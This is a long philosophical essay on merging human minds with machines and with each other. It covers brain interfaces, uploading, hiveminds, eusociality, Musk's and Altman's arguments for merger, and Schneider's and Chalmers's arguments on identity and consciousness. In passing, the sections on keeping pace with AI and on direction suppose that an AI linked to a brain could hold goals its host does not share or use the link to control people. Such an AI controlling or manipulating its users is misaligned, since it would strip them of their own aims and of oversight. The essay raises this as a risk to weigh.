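# Merging with machines and forming hiveminds: good future or dystopia?

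## What merger, hivemind and eusociality mean

Proposals for merging human minds come in two forms. In a human-machine merger, a person's mind joins with artificial systems so closely that person and machine work as one. In mind fusion, two or more separate minds become one, partly or completely, temporarily or permanently. Philosophers, engineers and science-fiction writers have discussed both for decades, often together, and have borrowed words like "hive" and "superorganism" from biologists who study ants and bees. It helps to keep the terms separate, because a person can welcome one kind of merger and dread the other.

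### Merging with machines

The mildest cases are implants, which some people already have. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through 16 to 22 electrodes, enough for many recipients to understand everyday speech without visual cues (Sotala and Valpola, 2012, *Coalescing Minds*). People who talk of merging with AI usually mean a larger step, a brain-computer interface, which reads brain signals into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or does both. Philosopher Susan Schneider's Nautilus essay *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* uses the example of "neural lace", an injectable mesh that would connect the brain directly to computers. Elon Musk's company Neuralink made neural lace one of its first aims.

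The exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), is a further step toward merger. Sotala and Valpola imagine a prosthesis that would integrate with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts do with one another. As the biological brain aged and failed, the exocortex could take over its functions, until the person existed in the exocortex alone. They concede that engineers would also have to replace the brain regions outside the cortex. Someone who had moved most but not all functions across would be a partial upload.

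Gradual replacement can also happen one neuron at a time, as Chalmers (2014) describes in *Mind Uploading*. A tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and takes its place once the simulation is good enough. The device then moves to another neuron and repeats the process until no biological neurons remain. By then, the processing may run on a computer outside the skull.

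In another method, technicians would freeze a brain, scan it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the data into a computer model. The result would be an emulation, a program that reproduces how a particular human brain works and can be copied. Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, uses "mind uploading" only for transfer by whole-brain emulation, while Chalmers also uses it for gradual replacement.

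Cases along this range differ in how much of the biological brain is left and in whether the original and the new system could exist side by side. Both differences matter to whether the person survives, so an objection to emulation does not necessarily apply to an implant.

### Joining minds to one another

Sotala and Valpola also give a fairly concrete picture of mind fusion, which they call coalescence. Physical or software connections link two brains the way neurons link the regions within each. The brains begin to exchange signals as if they were parts of one brain, and eventually each mind can consciously recall whatever the other can. The result might have one stream of conscious thought or several, depending on how engineers built the link.

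Fusion comes in degrees, which *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) illustrates with three imaginary couples. "Connected companions" text and call each other often, as many modern couples do, but share nothing directly from brain to brain. A "harmonized pair" uses a brain-to-brain interface, which reads signals from one brain and delivers information from them to another. The partners share some thoughts and occasionally emotions this way, but each remains a distinct person. A "singular duo" has blended completely into one new psychology. A real couple's place on this range would depend on how long the connection lasts, how much voluntary control each partner keeps, and whether either can still recall certain memories or have certain experiences without the other's brain.

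Merging with a machine and merging with other minds can each happen without the other. Suppose a company emulates one woman's brain and runs the program on a server. She (or her successor) has merged with a machine as thoroughly as anyone could, but she shares her mind with nobody. Sotala and Valpola observe that most writing on uploads before 2012 assumed that uploads would stay separate, and that even two copies of one person would have no special way to pass new information to each other. Joining minds also does not require a machine. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Zohny and Savulescu recount that each twin can report what the other's eyes see. This is a partial joining at most, and whether the twins literally share experiences remains open.

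In practice, technology may blur the line between merging with machines and merging with other people. In today's brain-to-brain interfaces, a computer relays signals between the participants. In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) anticipate a "brain-computer-brain interface" in which the computer would also organise what the participants think and perhaps add thoughts of its own, so that people would merge with one another and with a machine at once. Star Trek's Borg are the familiar fictional version. As described in *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of brain interfaces, they absorb people into their Collective by injecting them with microscopic machines.

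### Two senses of "hivemind", and two axes

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) offers the fullest definition of a hivemind. In the broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members remain individuals but together form a further agent of some moral significance. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective. They can't be recovered as separate entities and no longer have moral value of their own. A "society" in this paper can be as small as two people.

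Danaher and Petersen doubt that a sharp line divides the two senses of "hivemind". They ask how far the agents have merged and how far moral emphasis has moved from the members to the whole. These are separate questions, though the narrow definition combines them. A tyranny may treat its subjects as worthless while each remains a fully distinct person, so it would not be a hivemind in the narrow sense.

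They then measure integration along two axes. Rational unity is the degree to which a group shares beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, and so acts as one agent. Phenomenological unity is the degree to which its members share the same felt experiences, such as sights, tastes or pains. A group's score on either axis depends on how much its members share and for how long. Only groups that score high on both are radically unlike anything in ordinary life.

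A married couple ranks fairly high on the rational axis and near the bottom of the phenomenological one. Danaher and Petersen think intimate partners can sustain joint agency for long periods, even if they quarrel, since a single person also has conflicting wants. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard also accepts that groups can be agents, but she holds that, as things stand, the human body is the basic kind of agent, because the drives within one body must settle on a single plan of action, while a couple can go separate ways for an afternoon.

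A company also has goals and plans, and many writers treat it as an agent, though usually a looser one than a couple. They disagree about how loose. Bryce Huebner, whose book *Macrocognition* sets out criteria for group minds, thinks true large-scale ones are rare, but he allows that minds come in degrees and that many groups come close. On the phenomenological axis, a company would seem to score zero. But Danaher and Petersen cite Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that if materialism is true (if minds are wholly physical), the United States is probably conscious, and they infer that nearly everyone already belongs to a phenomenologically unified hivemind. That inference looks too quick, because Schwitzgebel's claim is about whether the whole has experiences, while the axis measures whether the members have the same ones, and a conscious nation could be made up of citizens who share no experiences.

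An ant colony is harder to classify. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) imitated predators by removing ants from house-hunting *Temnothorax albipennis* colonies. The colony evacuated when they took ants from inside the nest, and withdrew into the nest when they took ants from the edge of the scouted area. Honeybee swarms also choose a home collectively. Scouts bring back information about nearby sites, and the swarm settles on one and nearly always follows the choice unanimously, according to *Evidence of Critical Dynamics in Movements of Bees inside a Hive*.

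These insects have a great deal of rational unity if coordinated behaviour is enough for it, but if it requires shared beliefs and desires, someone must first show that a colony has them. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* proposes testing whether psychological terms properly apply to a colony by checking whether it has a feedback system that regulates its subsystems. None of this is evidence about whether one ant feels what another feels, so the colony's phenomenological score is unknown.

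The Borg, the standard picture of a hivemind in the narrow sense, are high on both axes because they are fictional and were invented that way. Writers disagree about how far such a society is from human life. Tim Christie, who built a thought experiment around a Borg-like society, finds its morality so different from ours that it is hard even to imagine. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could approach it by small steps.

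### Four kinds of technology for collective minds

The two axes describe what a group ends up sharing. Lyreskog and colleagues use two other scales, directness and directionality, to sort the technologies that might bring about that sharing. Directness is the extent to which a device stimulates the receiver's brain rather than going through speech, writing or the senses. Directionality covers how many ways information flows, from one sender to one receiver at the low end to among all participants at the high end. It also includes the number of connections and how evenly the data spread.

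| Kind | Directness | Directionality | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiMinds | Low | Low | Social media and messaging platforms |
| UniMinds | High | Low | Most current brain-to-brain interfaces, with a few senders and a few receivers |
| NetMinds | Low | High | "Swarm intelligence" software that pools the judgements of many users |
| MacroMinds | High | High | Hypothetical: many brains and a computer, all sending and receiving |

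The line between DigiMinds and NetMinds is less clear than the table suggests, because everyone in a group chat both sends and receives. The difference seems to be what Lyreskog and colleagues call the Organizer, a program that weighs input from hundreds or thousands of people and steers them towards a decision. They say that without it, a NetMind would collapse into a chaotic chatroom.

They doubt that DigiMinds are collective minds. They define a collective mind as a network of individuals who sense, think or decide together in real time, and who can act collectively without intending to collaborate or feeling that they are. People in a group chat know they are working together, but contributors to a large NetMind may not, and perhaps none of them would recognise the final decision as their own. This challenges standard philosophical accounts of joint action, such as Michael Bratman's,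 on which two people act together only if each intends that they do so and both know it.

UniMinds and MacroMinds each have a weak form, in which people only collaborate, and a strong form, in which a new joint entity appears. A weak UniMind might not be a hivemind even in the broad sense, because it creates no new agent. A strong one could be a hivemind in the broad sense, but would be one in the narrow sense only if its members had dissolved. Lyreskog and colleagues define the four kinds by technical capacity alone, not by what their members feel, and they leave open whether a feeling of togetherness would matter morally.

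### Eusociality, and why a colony need not have a mind

Designers model much swarm software on insect colonies. The biological term for how these insects live is "eusociality", which, unlike "hivemind", doesn't imply that a colony has a mind. A species is eusocial if it meets three criteria: generations overlap, group members cooperate in caring for the young, and some individuals breed while many others are temporarily or permanently sterile. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies leads to the false perception of a social continuum* reports that Suzanne Batra coined the word "eusocial" and that Charles Michener and E. O. Wilson extended it. All ants and termites qualify, along with some bees and wasps.

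Biologists disagree about which species are eusocial. *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* lists aphids, thrips, shrimps, beetles and naked mole-rats among the animals later classed as eusocial. It notes that many researchers exclude certain parasitic wasps, even though they have soldier larvae, because their generations do not overlap. The status of naked mole-rats is also disputed. *The naked truth*, a review of myths about the species, reports that fewer than 1% of them were able to reproduce in laboratory studies, but that they lack the specialised castes, fixed before sexual maturity, that a stricter definition requires.

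These disputes are about breeding and bodies, and no side appeals to shared thoughts or feelings. Nor does the term "superorganism", which means a group so integrated that it behaves, and may be selected, as a single organism. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler applied the idea to ant colonies early in the twentieth century. *Revising the Superorganism* gives his reasons: a colony acts as a cohesive unit, persists over time, develops, and in some species is the unit that reproduces. None of this requires thought or feeling, since an oak tree does it all. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes Wheeler's comparison of a colony to an animal's body, in which the queen corresponds to the egg and the castes to the tissues.

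Ant colonies solve problems that seem to require a mind, though each ant has a small brain. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* attributes their collective intelligence to interactions between individuals, together with the large structures they build. Each ant can respond to its neighbours and surroundings without any ant, or the colony as a whole, understanding the problem. So neither eusociality nor clever group behaviour is enough to show that a colony has a mind, though it may still have one.

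Hiveminds and eusociality can exist separately. Two spouses with a perfect brain link would be a hivemind but would not be eusocial, while a human society that confined breeding to a few people and set everyone else to raising the children could be eusocial even if minds stayed as private as they are now. A forecast that evolution or competition will make humans live more like ants is therefore different from a forecast that minds will fuse, even when both are called a "hive".

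### Possible, likely, good

Whether a merged future is possible, whether it is likely, and whether it would be good are separate questions, and writers sometimes answer a different one from the one they appear to be answering. Sotala and Valpola argue that merging is possible in principle, and admit that they pass over many details that only experiments can settle. Whether it is likely depends on what people want, what they can afford and what their rivals do. Danaher and Petersen doubt that people would resist a convenient device for sharing thoughts and sensations, but they add that the temptation to use it would not be a reason to do so.

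Their main claim belongs to axiology, the theory of what makes outcomes good or better than others. They claim only that a hivemind society is one desirable future among several, not that it is the best. Showing that some individualist future would be better does not refute this, and neither does showing that hiveminds will never be built. The worry about competition, by contrast, is about what might happen, whether or not it is desirable. If merged groups outperformed everyone else, they might spread even though hardly anyone would have chosen beforehand to live in one.

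## The case for merging humans with machines

Advocates of merging humans with machines argue that people who don't merge could fall behind AI, which would be a reason to merge even for someone who disliked the idea. They also point out that tools already do part of people's thinking, and they hope merging will bring longer lives and larger minds. A larger mind would be a reason to merge even if AI threatened nobody.

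### Keeping pace with AI

In February 2017, Elon Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that humans communicate so much more slowly than computers that they risk becoming useless as AI spreads. He proposed a "merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" (Fortune, 2017) through a fast link to the brain. He thought the problem was mostly output, presumably because people can take in a picture at a glance but have to type or speak a reply.

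Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he later pointed out that humans pushed gorillas and chimpanzees into small corners of the world after becoming much smarter than them. He thinks the same could happen to humans. Even in a benign AI scenario, he says, "we will be left behind", but with an interface people could "go along for the ride" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

Musk measures progress towards merging humans with machines in bits per second. In August 2024, he hoped for 100 or 1,000 bits per second and perhaps a megabit per second within five years, faster than anyone can type or speak (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He repeated the larger aim in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, describing Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

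Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all arrive unless humans destroy themselves first. He wrote that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. Humans might then be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system). He called merging "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team.

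It isn't clear that merging would prevent conflict. Altman counts many things as a merge, including everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In his account, the team's members avoid conflict because they care about one another, and connecting a brain to a machine doesn't guarantee that. Humans already belong to one species and still fight wars, and an AI system wired into a brain could have goals its host does not share. His worry seems to be a better argument for building AI that cares about people, whether or not anyone connects it to a brain.

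Altman has since softened his tone. TechRadar quotes a 2025 post in which he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) contrasts the old essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. The two positions partly overlap, since he had proposed the merge as a way to avoid replacement.

### What the companies say they are for

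The companies describe their aims more mildly than their founders do. Neuralink's stated mission, which doesn't mention AI, is a general brain interface that restores autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and will "unlock human potential tomorrow". The medical half of that statement was on the company's website in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. Neuralink does intend to go beyond medicine. Its president, DJ Seo, hopes to see an "otherwise healthy person" with an implant by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

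Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Merge Labs aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI invested because it expects brain interfaces to let people express more directly what they want from AI. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself" (AI that can do most of what people can). He argued that it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world.

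None of this commits Merge Labs to the claim that people must merge with machines or be left behind, and its products may never test that claim. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reported that, as of October 2026, the company had not said publicly which medical or commercial uses it would offer.

### The bottleneck

Neither Musk nor Altman sets the keeping-pace argument out in steps, but it seems to need these four claims:

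1. AI systems will become better than unaided people at most of the work and planning through which people earn a living and run their affairs.
2. People who fall that far behind will lose their livelihoods, their influence or their safety.
3. Nobody can prevent this by stopping or slowing AI.
4. A person merged with AI would stay roughly level with AI that has merged with nobody.

The claim about AI's abilities is harder to dismiss than it was when Musk spoke in Dubai. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth in a year. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a correction two months later cut recent models' scores by up to a fifth, but the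 growth is still very fast.

Altman thinks progress "probably cannot be stopped", yet he ends his essay by asking for worldwide coordination on the merge. I see no obvious reason why governments that could coordinate on the merge could not also coordinate on slowing progress.

The claim that a merged person would keep up looks weakest. Suppose a person and an AI system take 100 minutes to do a task, 10 for the person's part and 90 for the machine's, and only the machine then gets faster. The last column assumes that a machine working alone would also have taken 100 minutes at the start.

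| Machine becomes | Hybrid's time | Hybrid's gain | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 19 minutes | 5.3 times | 10 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 minutes | 9.2 times | 1 minute |
| 1,000 times faster | 10.09 minutes | 9.9 times | 6 seconds |
| Instantaneous | 10 minutes | 10 times | No time at all |

In general, if the person's share of the original time is *h* and the machine becomes *k* times faster, the pair works 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times as fast as before. As *k* grows, the gain approaches 1/*h*, which is ten here. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. Running many tasks at once doesn't remove the limit, because each task still needs ten minutes of a person's attention, so one person could complete 48 in an eight-hour day.

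Musk would presumably answer that the link needs more bandwidth. Suppose the person spends six of the ten minutes reading and typing and four thinking. A perfect link would remove the six, and the hybrid could then reach a 25-fold gain. But a megabit connection would not shorten the four minutes of thought, which still run at the speed of neurons.

The person could also hand over more of the work to the machine. If her share fell to one minute, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. But each cut would also reduce what she contributes, and if her share fell to nothing, she would keep pace only because the machine did all the work.

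All of this assumes that the machine can do the person's part at least as well as she can. Where it can't, the two together outperform the machine alone, however slow she is. The blogger Scott Alexander gives chess as an example in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks AI in general might go through a similar period, but he expects it to end before anyone can merge with a machine.

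### Direction instead of speed

A defender of merging can reply that chess is a misleading model. The rules of chess define winning, so nobody has to give an engine a goal. Outside chess, somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and the purpose of merging might be to keep that decision with humans, even if they are slow. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will struggle to maintain their "collective grasp on the world" without other breakthroughs alongside AI, and that a faster fusion of people and machines will be one of them.

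I think this is a better argument than the one about speed, but it depends on what abilities a person needs to direct a machine thousands of times faster than she is.

First, the aims have to be her own. A link that can write to the brain might change what she wants, and Fortune's 2022 article objects that a superintelligent machine could use Musk's two-way channel to control people. As evidence that the merge has already begun, Altman says that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. If that is merging, it has so far weakened people's control over their own lives.

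She also has to understand the machine's proposals well enough to judge whether they serve her aims. OpenAI expects brain interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Her control would then depend on how accurately the AI guessed what she meant. She could check the guess, but that would take time and bring back the bottleneck.

A person linked to a machine must also be able to refuse its decisions before it is too late. If the machine makes a thousand decisions in the time she takes to review one, she must either leave 999 unexamined or slow the machine down a thousandfold. She could sensibly compromise by setting general goals and leaving the details to the machine, as a company's owner does with a manager. This may be the most control anyone can have over something so fast. But she could set those goals by speaking. A brain link would help only if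 it conveyed her aims better than words do or helped her understand the machine better than a screen does, and a higher data rate is not evidence that it would do either.

Some people who welcome merger don't expect humans to remain in charge. An essay published by Edge looks forward to an "ever richer intermingling of human and machine capabilities", but concedes that humanity's distinctive contribution will gradually fade and that by then "we may not actually care". Not caring would itself be a failure for anyone who wanted to merge in order to stay in charge.

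### Would people merge by default?

Alexander doesn't think humans will merge with machines by default. He points out that humans have never merged with their tools, and not only because they lacked the technology. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. Merging with AI would be harder still, because the brain is so complicated. He says an interface that lets someone do sums by thought is not much better than a handheld calculator. A real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still that person's brain. He can imagine a few rich eccentrics doing this in the far future, after AI has solved the technical problems, but they would be only slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

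The history of tools is weaker evidence than he suggests. Surgeons already implant devices that restore a lost function, such as cochlear implants, and the companies hope to move from there to enhancement in small steps. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". Venture investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion in the decade to 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited in Mint's *From Musk to Meta*. But these are investments in interfaces, and Alexander argues that an interface falls far short of a merger. If he is right, commercial demand could give millions of people brain interfaces without producing the hybrid that Musk describes.

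### Tools that already belong to the mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would say that people have already merged with tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagine three ways of playing Tetris, the video game in which falling shapes have to fit into slots. One player rotates the shapes in her head, another presses a button to rotate them on the screen, and a third uses a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the three cases are alike. Their principle is that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

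Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address there and goes too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They apply this only to objects that a person relies on as Otto relies on his notebook. He always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information in it at some earlier time, though they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

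"The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that an object can be part of a person's mind. Its main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. If that is right, merging with a machine would continue something people have done since they learned to write, a conclusion Clark drew in his later book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). An implant would do the notebook's job better, and someone who objects to it because it isn't biological would have to explain why they accept the notebook, which isn't biological either.

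Critics, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that something can constantly affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their view removes an objection to merging but gives people little reason to do it. If it doesn't matter whether a process happens inside the skull, putting a device there achieves nothing in itself. The implant would have to be faster or more reliable than a phone, so the case for merging again depends on bandwidth.

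Another difference is that Otto's notebook gives him back what he put into it, while an AI system produces conclusions he has never considered and so can't have accepted earlier. If he trusts them automatically, the system comes closer to being part of his mind, but he no longer checks them. People trust their own memories in the same way, so this is not always a mistake, but it is a risk when a company has trained the system and can change it overnight. The more fully a tool meets the conditions for being part of someone's mind, the less that person supervises it, and the argument from direction requires supervision.

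### Longer life and larger minds

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and longtime Google researcher, wants humans to merge with machines because he thinks it would make them far more intelligent. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning judges could not tell it from a human in conversation. During the 2030s, he expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the cortex to additional layers running on computers in the cloud. He predicts that by 2045 this will have expanded human intelligence millions of times over, a point he calls the Singularity.

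Kurzweil's case that this would be good rests partly on evolution. He argues that a larger cortex gave human ancestors more levels of abstraction, which led to language, art and science. He expects further layers to make possible kinds of thought and expression that people today can't imagine, just as other primates can't imagine music. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that hopes to reach the brain with nanoparticles taken through the nose. People exist to "expand who we are", he said then, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, and "we want to merge the smartphone with the brain". The headset on display at the event was a non-working mock-up.

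A few people are already planning around such hopes. Mint reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until Neuralink or a similar technology can augment their intelligence. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, suggests that the capabilities Wang is counting on may not work as he imagines.

Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, when each year of medical research adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy. Ageing would then no longer bring death steadily closer, but accidents could still kill them. Later, people would guard against accidents by backing up the information in their brains.

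Only the backup requires a merger. If AI helps researchers cure heart disease or slow ageing, patients can benefit without connecting their brains to machines. The medical stage is therefore a reason to want better AI in medicine, but not a reason to merge with it.

The larger mind does require a merger, and Kurzweil has an answer, which Musk lacks, to the problem that the person is the slow part of the hybrid. If the added layers are part of the person, she can think at the speed of the cloud without waiting for her biological neurons at each step. By the same reasoning, someone whose brain fails goes on living in whatever backup carries her pattern of thought. In Nautilus, Schneider quotes Kurzweil comparing himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists while the molecules change. On his argument, therefore, the person who merges gains a longer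 life and greater capacity only if a person is such a pattern, and only if she is still the same person once most of the pattern runs on a machine.

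## The case that merging with machines ends the person

Susan Schneider thinks nobody is entitled to assume, as Kurzweil does, that a person would survive merging with a machine. She shares many aims with transhumanists, who want technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. But she worries that a person who merges could die in the process, and that neither the being that replaced the person nor the person's friends could tell.

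### Schneider's argument

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imaginary clinic in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells brain enhancements. Human Calculator gives customers the mathematical ability of a savant, and Zen Garden gives them a Zen master's meditative states. The clinic may soon sell Merge, a series of enhancements that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the surgery is safe and nobody misuses the chips, should a customer buy Merge?

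A person who buys Merge wants to live longer or think better, but it can do neither for her if she no longer exists. Philosophers call the properties that a thing must have for as long as it exists its essential properties. If Merge removes one of hers, she ceases to exist, even if the being in the cloud thrives. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what a person's essential properties are, and on some of their leading theories, Merge would destroy her. An experiment could not easily settle the matter, because her successor would have her memories and habits and would probably believe it was her whether or not she had survived. Turner and Schneider conclude that there is too much disagreement for anyone to know whether such "enhancements" would extend a life or end it.

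This argument from ignorance is weaker than the claim that merging kills. How persuasive it should be depends on what the theories imply and what the customer stands to lose.

### One per cent at a time

In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider asks of someone who keeps adding one chip after another, "At what point will you even be you?" Suppose surgeons replace a woman's brain with chips over the five years that Merge takes, one per cent about every eighteen days, and each chip does exactly what the tissue did and nothing more.

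On dualist theories, she persists because something immaterial, such as a soul, persists. She survives all hundred operations if her soul stays with the chips, and dies at whichever operation it departs. If souls can't be divided, it would have to depart at a single operation, perhaps the 37th, and nobody could find out which, because the chips would keep her talking and acting as before. Turner and Schneider say her decision would depend on whether she had grounds for believing that the soul would stay, but it is hard to think what those grounds could be.

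Her survival is easier to defend on psychological theories, which hold that a person survives by inheriting memories, beliefs and personality from her earlier self. Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom hold a computational version called patternism, on which a person is in essence the algorithm that her brain runs. If the chips preserve all this, she survives the hundredth operation as surely as the first. But Merge is supposed to make her superintelligent, and if the upgrades change her memories or character radically enough, they could break that psychological continuity even if every neuron stayed in place.

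The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd think she also needs an integrated story of her life. Turner and Schneider are unsure whether she would still meet that condition if a device composed the story for her.

According to brain-based materialism, she is the material of her brain and body, and thought can't move to a different material. Turner and Schneider conclude that at some point her biological brain would be so diminished that she would have ended her life without meaning to. They don't say where that point lies, and no percentage seems a better cutoff than those close to it.

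A defender of this theory has to define "material" carefully. Schneider points out in Nautilus that the matter in a person's body in first grade has since gone, so anyone who simply was that matter would have ceased to exist long ago. "Material" therefore has to mean something like a living organ that renews itself. But the hundred operations also produce roughly that, an organ that swaps its parts and keeps working, so someone could insist that the woman still has the same brain in a new material.

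The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with two cases. In one, a surgeon performs a hundred operations on Parfit's brain, each replacing a hundredth of it with a replica. In the other, the surgeon removes all hundred parts before inserting any replicas. Both procedures produce the same new brain. They differ only in whether new parts were connected to old ones for a time, and Parfit could not believe that this determined whether he lived or died.

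Finally, some philosophers think there is no self, a view Turner and Schneider associate with Hume, Nietzsche and the Buddha. If this is true, the woman does not survive the operations, just as no one survives an ordinary week. She can base her decision about the chips on other grounds, such as whether they would reduce suffering or whether she would like such an intelligent successor to exist.

Turner and Schneider also object directly to treating a person as software. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no place or date, while minds exist in time and make bodies move. This seems too quick, because a patternist can say that a person is a particular run of the program, which happens somewhere and has effects. But then a second run seems to be a second person, which leads to the problem with copies.

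### Two Jakes

Schneider takes her example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. He pays a company to scan his brain and load its configuration into an android body, expecting to wake up as the android. Instead, he comes out of the scanner in his old body, still dying, while the android begins a separate life as Jake Sullivan.

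If having the same pattern is enough to be the same person, then the Jake who went in is both the man who came out and the android. Because identity is transitive, the man and the android would then have to be one person. But the man goes to a moon colony to die while the android carries on with his life, and one person can't be both dead and alive. Having the same pattern therefore can't be enough to be Jake.

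One fix is to require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. That makes the man on the moon the real Jake, but it means the scan never saved anybody. Schneider remarks that few customers would have signed up on those terms.

Gradual replacement passes this test, since the woman with the chips stays in her skull until the pattern moves to the cloud. But the problem of copies can still arise. Suppose the surgeons keep alive each piece of tissue they remove and assemble the pieces in another body. After the hundredth operation there are two candidates for being her, one with an unbroken history and one with all the original neurons. Thomas Hobbes raised the same puzzle in the seventeenth century about a ship and its discarded planks.

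A psychological theorist can instead add that continuity preserves identity only when just one successor has it. The android would then be Jake if the man had died on the table, but not if he had lived. The android itself would be the same in both cases, so whether it was Jake would depend on what happened to somebody else's body.

### Whether the chips would feel anything

Even if the woman's pattern continues, the chips might not support experience. Schneider writes in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that if microchips are the wrong material for consciousness, replacing parts of a brain with them would "diminish or end your life as a conscious being". The result could be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. The need to stay conscious might then limit how far humans could enhance themselves, while AI systems would face no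 such limit.

Schneider separates this worry from the one about identity, because an upload could be conscious and still be somebody else. She also thinks it is easier to test. In her "chip test", surgeons replace tissue in an area responsible for some part of a patient's consciousness with a chip, then observe what the patient does and says. If the patient reports that part of their experience has gone, chips of that kind cannot support that part of consciousness.

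In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that machine replacements for the brain would be conscious if they copied its organisation closely enough. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, like the redness of red. To refute the idea that a silicon copy of his brain could have no qualia, Chalmers first supposes that it is true. He calls this copy Robot and imagines a series of cases between himself and Robot, with slightly more silicon in each. Everyone in the series has a throbbing headache and is at a basketball game with bright uniforms and shouting fans.

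If Robot is not conscious, experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappears all at once, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers finds that bizarre, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. If experience fades instead, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red and feels a twinge where Chalmers has a headache. But Joe's chips do just what the neurons did, so he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about his head. He is awake and rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that experience never fades, in which case Robot is conscious too.

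The argument assumes that a rational conscious being can't be so badly mistaken about its own experience. Chalmers acknowledges that some blind patients insist they can see, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. He also considers John Searle's suggestion that the patient would know he was going blind but be unable to tell anyone. The patient would want to cry out, but would hear his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold this new belief, since its organisation has not changed.

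People who doubt that chips can feel may not grant the assumption. They already think Robot describes bright red uniforms while experiencing nothing, so they accept that the right organisation can produce such descriptions without the experience, and Joe's descriptions come from the same organisation. Chalmers can reply that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious. But so far, all the conscious beings whose reports anyone has had reason to trust have had brains made of neurons, and Joe's is half silicon.

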